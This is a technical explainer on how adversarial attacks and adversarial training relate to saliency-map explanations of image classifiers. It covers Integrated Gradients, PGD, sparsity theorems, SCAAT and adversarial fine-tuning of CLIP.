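# Using adversarial machine learning to improve explanations of neural networks

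## Saliency maps, attributions and adversarial examples

Adversarial machine learning is the study of small input changes chosen to make a machine-learning model fail, and of ways to train models that withstand them. Researchers also use its tools to explain why a neural network gave the output it did. Some train the network to resist attacks and find that explanations of it look cleaner. Others use attacks to work out which parts of an input matter. Much of this work produces explanations that are more stable or more visually appealing, but it is often less clear whether they also describe what the network does more accurately.

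Most of the explanations discussed here are attributions. An attribution scores each feature of one input by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the features are pixels. A saliency map shows their scores as a picture that is brighter where the score is higher.

### The input gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If F(x) is the score that a network gives to a class such as "dog" for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes and the other components stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues displayed these derivatives as images in *Deep Inside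 Convolutional Networks* (2013). A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so their map shows the largest absolute derivative of the three.

The idea comes from linear models, where the derivative with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient is only a first-order approximation of the features' contributions, valid close to x (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Explainability*).

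That local slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is usually called saturation, and it can also occur where the function isn't perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output at x = 1 is about 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the gradient at x = 1 is about 0.034.

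### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to accumulate the gradient on the way to the input instead of reading it off at the end. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features; for images they suggest a black picture. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α increases from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature from baseline to input. In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total increase in the output. In practice, a program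 approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient.

Unlike the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of −4 means that the feature accounts for a fall of 4 in the output, relative to the baseline.

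The gradient and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions even when nothing saturates. For example, the model F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3 outputs 2 for the input (1, 8). Its gradient is (3, −0.5) everywhere, so the integral for each feature equals that feature's weight, and the Integrated Gradients score is the weight times the feature's difference from its baseline value.

| Attribution at (1, 8) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores | Change in output from baseline |
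|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | no baseline |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −4 | −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | −4 | −4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

The gradient gives x₁ six times the importance of x₂. Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, gives x₂ more importance because its distance from the baseline more than makes up for its small weight. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature, while Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output from the baseline.

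Moving the baseline to (1, 0) reduces the score of x₁ to zero, because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline value. Similarly, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline fails to highlight the body of a black object in a photograph. A reader therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the map.

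Completeness also fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with F = min(x₁, x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the full change of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the features could switch from their baseline to their actual values, attributes ½ to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

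### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model actually uses. It is plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Sarpong and Commey credit Jacovi and Goldberg with separating the two, which researchers had often run together. Stability is a different matter again: it is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. One common measure, max-sensitivity, takes the attribution A at the input x and at every point y within a distance r of it, and records the largest gap:

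max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖A(y) − A(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A saliency map that gives every pixel the same score for every input is perfectly stable, with a max-sensitivity of zero, but it contains no information about the model.

A saliency map can look plausible without being faithful to the model. One well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose that such a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, and the saliency map shows a crisp outline of the dog. Most viewers would approve of the map, even though it hides the reason for the error. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, can produce such maps. Wang and colleagues explain that the method partly reconstructs the input picture, so the animal stands out whether or not the model relied on it. A faithful map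 of the same decision would highlight the snow, which would look like a mistake to someone expecting a dog.

A faithful attribution can also be unstable. In the ReLU example above, the gradient is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01. Both values are correct local slopes, but the attribution falls from its maximum to zero while the output changes by 0.01. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.99 and 1 at the same two points, so this instability depends on the method as well as the model.

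An attribution can be made more stable without becoming less faithful, however. Sarpong and Commey report a result by Yeh and colleagues on smoothing, which averages an attribution over nearby inputs. Smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen "infidelity", the mean squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. But a steadier map is not necessarily more faithful, since the constant map is perfectly stable and not faithful.

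### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker needs little more than the gradient that produces a saliency map. The gradient shows how changing each pixel would raise the score for "dog", so making the opposite changes would lower it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. They chose a wrong class and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, keeping every pixel within its valid range. They altered a series of ordinary pictures so that one network, AlexNet, classified them as ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation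 of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

Later work usually turns the search around. The researcher fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, and looks for the most damaging change within it. The budget needs a norm, a way to measure the size of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), and two are common:

- The l2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of δ₁² + … + δₙ².
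- The l-infinity norm is the largest single |δᵢ|, so a budget of ε lets the attacker move every pixel by up to ε at once.

The choice between an l-infinity and an l2 budget affects what kinds of change an attacker can make. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. An l-infinity budget of 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets the attacker change every value faintly, by up to 8 steps. If the attacker uses all of it, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74 on a scale of 0 to 1. An l2 budget of that size would also let the attacker switch three values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged.

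The two-feature model shows the same contrast. Suppose it predicts the positive class whenever F is above zero. At (1, 8), F is 2. Under an l-infinity budget, the best attack lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. Its direction depends only on the signs of the weights. F drops by 3.5ε, so any ε above about 0.57 changes the class. Under an l2 budget, the best attack moves directly against the gradient, so nearly all of the change goes into x₁. F drops by about 3.04ε, so ε must exceed about 0.66 to change the class.

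In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the l-infinity case to argue that even a linear model can be vulnerable to such attacks. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the model's score by εmn. With 150,000 inputs (roughly a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), average weights of 0.1 and an ε of 0.007, changes too small to see add up to a shift of 105. This argument led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which adds to the input ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces). On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

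The linear explanation has held up less well for deep networks than the attack has. The explanation assumes that the network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

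### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the function curves over the length of one large step, several small steps should make a better attack, with the gradient recomputed at each one. This method is called projected gradient descent, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is centred on it. For an l-infinity budget, it works as follows.

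1. Start at a random point within ε of the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

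In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss, θ for the network's weights and y for the correct label, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The steps can total 14, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget from anywhere inside it.

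The procedure finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better. They granted that isolated points with higher loss may exist, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe.

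Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the model. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training picks weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes within the budget and E is the average over examples. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the trainer solves the outer minimisation. The trainer takes a batch of examples, runs projected gradient descent on each, and updates the weights using the perturbed versions. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, and Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway.

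Adversarial training produces a classifier that is more robust than a standard one, which is trained without an attacker, but less accurate on untouched images. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, the robust classifier was right on 87.3% of untouched test images, compared with 95.2% for a standard classifier using the same kind of network. Under a 20-step attack, the robust classifier was right on 45.8%. Each update in adversarial training also takes seven extra gradient computations, and networks that were too small learned to predict a single class for every image. Saliency maps of robust classifiers are usually sparser and closer to the shape of the object, which first drew people interested in explanations to adversarial training.

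### Removal tests

Checking whether such a map is also more faithful requires a test that does not depend on a viewer's approval. The most common is the removal test. The experimenter ranks the pixels of an image by their scores, replaces the top few per cent with a filler such as black, the average colour or a blur, and runs the model again. If the scores picked out what the model uses, the model's accuracy or confidence should fall quickly, and faster than when random pixels are removed. The experimenter can also do the reverse, keeping only the top pixels and measuring how much of the prediction remains.

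On the two-feature model with 0 as the filler, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, from 2 to −1, and removing x₂ raises it by 4, from 2 to 6. These effects exactly match the Integrated Gradients scores from the baseline (0, 0) and contradict the gradient's ranking. The match is weaker evidence for Integrated Gradients than it seems, because the filler serves as the removal test's baseline, and removal tests tend to favour attributions that use the same baseline.

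The main weakness of the deletion test is that it creates images unlike the training data. Blacking out pixels leaves sharp edges not found in natural photographs, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score may drop just because the image is unfamiliar. The experimenter then can't tell whether the drop came from losing important pixels or from the holes left in the image. Nielsen and colleagues describe a partial remedy: also delete the least important pixels and compare the two curves, since both kinds of deletion leave edges. They also report a study by Tomsett and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in which removal tests ranked attribution methods inconsistently from image to image and gave different results depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

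ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a remedy that requires more computation. The experimenter deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the training and test sets, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network is trained on images with holes, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels held information that some model needs for the task, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them. Nielsen and colleagues add that the retrained network may learn from the shapes of the holes.

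### Where an adversary can enter

Researchers can use an adversary to train the model, compute the explanation, or test the explanation. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, whether the attack targets the prediction or the attribution. A better-looking map after training therefore describes a different model and gives little information about how the original one reached its decisions. Using an adversary to compute the explanation changes the attribution but not the model. For example, one method that Wang and colleagues review replaces the black baseline of Integrated Gradients with the closest adversarial example. In testing, the model and the explanation method can both stay fixed while the adversary searches for the inputs on which the explanation fails worst. These failures can easily be missed in an average over a test set.

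## Why adversarially trained classifiers give sparser saliency maps

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model's predictions, and its objective has no term for explanations. But in 2019 several groups noticed that it also changed saliency maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues and Kim and colleagues with the early observation that the maps of robust classifiers line up better with features a person would notice. Zhang and Zhu found that the maps of robust convolutional networks were sparser and concentrated on the shapes and contours of objects. Etmann and colleagues gave a theoretical justification, but only for linear classifiers.

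In a sparse saliency map, most pixels have scores near zero and a few have large scores. The sparsity is easiest to explain in a linear model, where the derivation takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and predicts the class from its sign. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and training lowers a loss that falls as the margin grows.

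As in the earlier two-feature model, the best l-infinity attack moves every feature by the full ε against the label, δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). Each feature then costs the classifier ε|wᵢ| of margin, so

worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

The attack therefore reduces the margin by ε for each unit of weight, whichever feature the weight is on. How much the weight adds to the margin without an attack depends on the feature. Let aᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ over the data, which is the feature's average value after flipping its sign for the negative class. A unit of positive weight on feature i adds aᵢ to the average margin without an attack and aᵢ − ε under attack. Below are these amounts for three features with ε = 0.1.

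| Feature | Average label-aligned value | Gain per unit of weight, no attack | Gain per unit of weight, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| x₃ | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Without an attacker, all three features are worth using. If the weight vector must have length 1, the weights with the largest average margin are (0.987, 0.158, 0.039), which are proportional to the averages. With the attacker, only x₁ is worth using, and the best weights are (1, 0, 0). The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the saliency map goes from three nonzero entries to one.

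An l2 attacker does not have this effect. The strongest l2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is the same for every weight vector of length 1, so the best weights stay at (0.987, 0.158, 0.039).

A feature that is weak in this sense can still be informative. Suppose x₃ is 0.02 for every positive example and −0.02 for every negative one. It identifies the class perfectly, and standard training can exploit it with a large weight. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse its sign on every example, so adversarial training drops it. The two classifiers then rely on different features, and the sparser map correctly shows that the adversarially trained classifier uses less of its input.

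### Weak features and the Gini index

The example maximises the average margin, which is simpler than a real loss. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, extended the argument to convex losses such as the logistic loss. They studied one step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, on a randomly drawn example that an l-infinity attacker has perturbed. With a learning rate of 1, weight i changes by

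g′ · (y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ))

where g′, which is never negative, is the slope of the loss at the worst-case margin. The second term in the brackets always pulls the weight towards zero.

Their theorem applies to a group of features that are independent of the others given the label. The average growth of the group's nonzero weights in one step is at most ḡ′(a − ε), where ḡ′ is the average slope and a is the group's average label-aligned value, weighted by the size of the weights and counted as negative where a weight has the wrong sign. For x₂ and x₃ with equal positive weights, a is 0.05 and the bound is −0.05ḡ′, so the weights shrink on average. If ε is zero, the bound is +0.05ḡ′, which allows the weights to grow.

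If all the weights in the group are zero, each one moves by ḡ′aᵢ on average, in the direction that helps classification. The weights of weak features therefore drift away from zero and get pushed back. The theorem describes the average change in a single step, not the weights at the end of training, which Chalasani and colleagues considered too hard to analyse directly.

Sparse weights lead to sparse Integrated Gradients in these models. For any model that applies a smooth function to w·x, the path integral has a closed form:

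IGᵢ(x) = [F(x) − F(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Integrated Gradients gives each feature the same share of the change in output as the feature contributes to the change in w·x, so a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution. Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients.

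To measure sparsity, they used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It sorts the absolute scores from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍ₙ₎, and computes

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) · (n − k + ½) / n

The Gini index is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one score is nonzero. In the three-feature example, it is 0.53 for the standard weights and 0.67, the maximum, for the robust weights. A large map of Gaussian noise has a Gini index of about 0.41, so a value between 0.40 and 0.49 does not indicate that a map is selective.

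Chalasani and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and linear models (logistic regression) on two tabular datasets. They compared adversarial training with l1 regularisation, the usual way to make weights sparse, which adds the l1 norm of the weights to the loss. The table gives the rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients and the loss of accuracy, both relative to standard training.

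| Dataset | Model | Gini rise, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini rise, l1 regularisation | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

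On the linear models, adversarial training and l1 regularisation give nearly the same results, as the algebra suggests. On the convolutional networks, l1 regularisation does little to make the saliency maps sparser. Many weights in a deep network can be zero while the gradient still spreads over every pixel, so the sparsity of the robust networks' maps has to be explained in terms of gradients.

### From weights to gradients

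Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give a short version of that explanation. If the budget is small, the loss near x is roughly linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x). The attacker's best move is again to push every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which raises the loss by ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. Adversarial training is then approximately

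minimise over θ: E[ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ ]

The l1 norm now applies to the input gradient, whatever the weights look like. An l1 penalty produces sparsity because shrinking a small entry lowers it as much as shrinking a large entry by the same amount. For example, reducing an entry from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.99. With a squared penalty, the change to the large entry would lower the penalty about 200 times as much, so there would be little pressure to shrink the small entry to zero.

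The approximation error grows with ε². The argument also describes only the training objective, so it does not establish that a trained network ends up with sparse gradients.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues proved a result about the trained network itself, for two classes (labelled 0 and 1) and networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They start from an objective with three terms:

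average loss + ε × TV + λ × weight decay

Total variation (TV) is the largest change in the output f that an attacker can cause within the budget, divided by ε, counting only rises for examples with label 0 and only falls for examples with label 1. Weight decay is half the sum of the squared weights and stops the weights from growing without limit.

The first two terms are equivalent to adversarial training when the loss is |f(x) − y| and the output stays between 0 and 1. For an example with label 0, the loss is f(x), so the worst-case loss is f(x) plus the largest rise in f, which equals the ordinary loss plus ε × TV. For most other losses, including the common cross-entropy loss, the objective is similar but not equivalent to adversarial training.

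As the attack budget ε shrinks, the largest increase in f per unit of budget approaches the steepest slope available to the attacker. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel by the full budget at once, so this slope is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, ‖∇f(x)‖₁. An l2 attacker moves along the gradient, so the slope is ‖∇f(x)‖₂. In both cases, the norm that measures the slope is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

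The theorem lets the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m go to infinity while ε and λ go to zero. A subsequence of the networks that minimise the objective then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers reach that loss, the limit is one that also minimises

E[ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ] + α[f]

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, which must be positive and finite. The Barron semi-norm [f] measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight decay penalty among all networks that represent f, including infinitely wide ones. For a linear classifier, the sum reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

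The adversary thus determines which of several equally good classifiers training produces. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. In an inner square, either label is equally likely at every point, so a decision boundary can take any path through it without losing accuracy. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there. Training against an l-infinity attacker produced one mostly parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one large component. With an l2 attacker, the boundary was smooth but roughly diagonal, so both components were large.

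The theorem's conditions are demanding. The budget ε must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that ε√m and ε√n/(log n)^1.5 both go to infinity. For example, the theorem permits m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The ratio (log n)^1.5/(ε√n) must then approach zero, but it is still about 5 with a million examples, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for networks of ordinary size. Training must also reach the minimum of the objective, or come within a gap that shrinks faster than ε. Finally, the data must have positive density throughout the input domain. This is doubtful for photographs, which fill very little of the space of possible pixel values.

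### Measurements beyond the theorem

In the experiment closest to the theorem, Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients, (√n − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)/(√n − 1), which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the TV objective. The order fits the theory, but the values are low, given that Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image would have a sparsity of about 0.21.

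They also tested deeper residual networks, with 18 layers (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and 50 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial training with larger l-infinity budgets gave gradients with a smaller l1 norm and more entries below a fixed threshold. Shrinking every entry by the same factor would improve both measures without making the map more selective. But Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on scale, also rose.

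The strongest evidence that the attacker's norm matters comes from training the same CIFAR-10 network against an l2 attacker. This improved robustness and lowered the l1 norm of the gradients, but their Hoyer sparsity hardly changed and fell slightly at larger budgets. Weight decay alone also had little effect. So at least on this network, robustness in general does not explain the sparser maps, which depend instead on the attacker's freedom to change all pixels at once.

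On ImageNet, most of the robust network's gradient entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero. In one example, the researchers computed the gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a picture of a hummingbird. The robust networks gave sparser and more structured maps for these wrong classes too, so a clean map is not evidence that the class it explains is in the picture.

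Lunk and colleagues expect their proof to extend to residual networks and to more than two classes, but they know of no comparable framework for deep networks in general. Their theorem also does not cover fixed budgets, such as the 8/255 often used on CIFAR-10. An l1 penalty also does not explain why the remaining pixels trace the outline of an object. Shuffling the pixels does not change the l1 norm, so the penalty itself does not favour an outline over the same pixel values scattered across the image. The alignment with shapes that Zhang and Zhu saw must come partly from the images or the network's architecture.

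### Choosing the norm to shape the map

If the limit on the attacker determines the penalty on the gradient, a designer can work backwards from the desired map. Gong and colleagues do this with the Fenchel conjugate, an operation from convex analysis. Suppose the attacker chooses a perturbation δ to maximize the loss minus a term h(δ). To first order, the attacker's best net gain is the largest value of δ·∇L − h(δ), which is by definition the conjugate of h evaluated at the gradient. The designer therefore picks the gradient penalty, computes its conjugate and uses the result as h.

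| What the attacker may do | Penalty on the gradient | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by at most ε | ε × l1 norm | Few pixels |
| Change each patch by at most ε in l2 length | ε × sum of the patches' l2 lengths | Few connected patches |
| Change each pixel by ε₁ for free, then pay a quadratic cost | ε₁ × l1 norm + ε₂ × squared l2 norm | Few pixels, steadier |
| Pay a quadratic cost that is lower where experts did not look | Squared l2 norm, heavier where experts did not look | Close to the experts' gaze |

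They tested the first three on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Standard training gave a Gini index of 0.465 and an accuracy of 89.0%. With the l1 penalty at strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the index rose to 0.567, 0.620 and 0.655, while accuracy was 90.5%, 84.1% and 78.9%. The mildest setting did not reduce accuracy, but the sparsest maps came from a network that made almost twice as many errors as the one with standard training. Scores on DiffROAR, a relative of the ROAR test, fell as the l1 penalty grew stronger. The patch penalty raised the Gini index only to between 0.49 and 0.53, which is unsurprising because it spares all the pixels of an important patch.

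Another experiment used synthetic images in which one region showed where an object was and another contained the features that determined its class. The standard network's map was brighter on the location, while the adversarially trained network's map was brighter on the distinguishing features. When only the distinguishing features counted as correct, the l1 penalty raised the share of them that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%. Under a finer scoring that also counted the location as correct, the share highlighted fell from 9.9% to 6.4% because the sparser map left out much of the location. Both scores compare the map with what is informative in the data, but a network may not use all of that information.

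Gong and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to cleaning up a noisy map afterwards. In one example, sparsifying a standard gradient map reduced its agreement with the original map by more than 82% on a removal-based score. Adversarial training avoids that loss because the map is still the plain gradient, although the network has been retrained.

The experiments also suggest that the first-order account is incomplete. If adversarial training worked only through the gradient penalty, adding the penalty directly to standard training should give similar maps. Gong and colleagues tried this and got no structured maps, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising such an objective. Lunk and colleagues report that earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) had more success with direct gradient penalties. Stronger attacks did not always help either, as multi-step attacks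 with the l1 penalty gave less sparse maps than one-step attacks.

The gaze-based penalty is explicitly designed to make saliency maps more plausible. On bird photographs for which experts' eye movements had been recorded, it raised the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map from 33% to 51%. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%, so matching the experts' gaze more closely did not help the network recognise the birds.

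### Attacking only the low-scored pixels

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the whole image, including the pixels that matter most, which is one reason it lowers accuracy. Saliency Constrained Adaptive Adversarial Training (*SCAAT*; Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) leaves those pixels unchanged. It processes each training image as follows.

1. Compute the gradient and mark the share q of the image with the lowest absolute scores.
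2. Run projected gradient descent on the marked pixels only, searching for the change that most alters the predicted probabilities.
3. Update the weights so that the network classifies the untouched image correctly and gives similar probabilities for the perturbed one.
4. After a warm-up period, raise q for this image if the network still classifies the perturbed version correctly, and lower it otherwise.

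The last step lets the attack perturb a larger share of the pixels in a picture that is mostly background than in a crowded one. On ImageNet, the Gini index of a ResNet-18 rose from 0.455 to 0.601, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. Training took 2.5 times as long as usual. A one-step attack reduced that to 1.4 times and still gave an index of 0.578.

Xu and colleagues also report a large gain in faithfulness in a removal test. They replaced the lowest-scored regions of each test image with random pixels, up to 20% of the image, and recorded the average drop in the prediction score. On ImageNet, this drop shrank from 0.085 to 0.001. Their main measure, which divides the drop from removing the highest-scored regions by the drop from removing the lowest-scored ones, rose from 3.84 to 321.

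Almost all of that rise comes from the denominator. Multiplying the ratio by its denominator gives a drop of about 0.33 for the standard network and 0.31 for SCAAT when the highest-scored regions are removed. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.17, so those regions mattered less to the SCAAT network's prediction than to the standard network's. SCAAT trains a network to ignore changes in low-scored pixels, and the test gives a better score to a network that ignores them. The result shows that the low scores are accurate for the new network, but it is no evidence that the high scores identify what the network uses any better than before.

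SCAAT also uses the network's own gradient to decide which pixels are irrelevant. Because of saturation, a pixel can matter even when its gradient is small, and training would then teach the network to ignore it. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues tried choosing the pixels with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but this made training much slower.

### Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder

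All these methods train a classifier against an attacker from the start. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies a large model, CLIP, after its original training. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map matching pictures and captions to nearby vectors. It can classify a picture without further training by measuring how similar the picture's vector is to the vector of each class name. The gradient of that similarity with respect to the pixels gives a saliency map. In the original CLIP, this map looks like noise and barely changes with the text.

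The fine-tuning needs images but no captions. If I is the vector that the original encoder gives to image x, the new encoder f solves

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of ½‖f(x + z + δ) − I‖² − h(δ) ]

The attacker tries to move the new vector away from the old one, and the encoder learns to keep it in place. Without the small Gaussian noise z, the encoder would start at a point where the distance, and hence the gradient, is zero. The function h limits the change in each pixel to ε and corresponds to a smoothed l1 penalty on the gradient. All caption vectors have length 1, so moving an image vector changes its similarity to any caption by at most the distance moved. The old text encoder therefore still works with the new image encoder. Training a medium-sized encoder for two passes over ImageNet took 34 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

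After fine-tuning, the maps were sparser and responded to the text. The highest-scored pixel also fell on the named object more often. For the plain gradient, the rate rose from 25.8% to 71.2%, and for Grad-CAM, a coarser map based on a late layer of the network, from 51.0% to 74.0%. For Grad-ECLIP, an attribution method designed for CLIP, it rose only from 86.6% to 87.4%. Grad-ECLIP could already find the object in the unmodified encoder, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from making the gradient easier to read. The specially designed penalty also made a modest difference. In a direct comparison using Grad-CAM, the rate was 74.3% with the penalty and 70.1% with FARE, an earlier fine-tuning method that aims only at robustness.

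The researchers also searched the encoder for concept detectors, which are neurons that respond to one recognisable concept, such as "cat". They used CLIP-dissect, a tool that compares a neuron's responses to a set of images with how well each image matches each of 20,000 common English words, then labels the neuron with the best-matching word. The matches were closer after fine-tuning, and according to the paper's overview figure, the number of concept detectors rose from 42 to 159. These counts depend on how close a match must be for a neuron to qualify. The test is also not fully independent of the model under study, because CLIP itself supplies the scores that link images to words.

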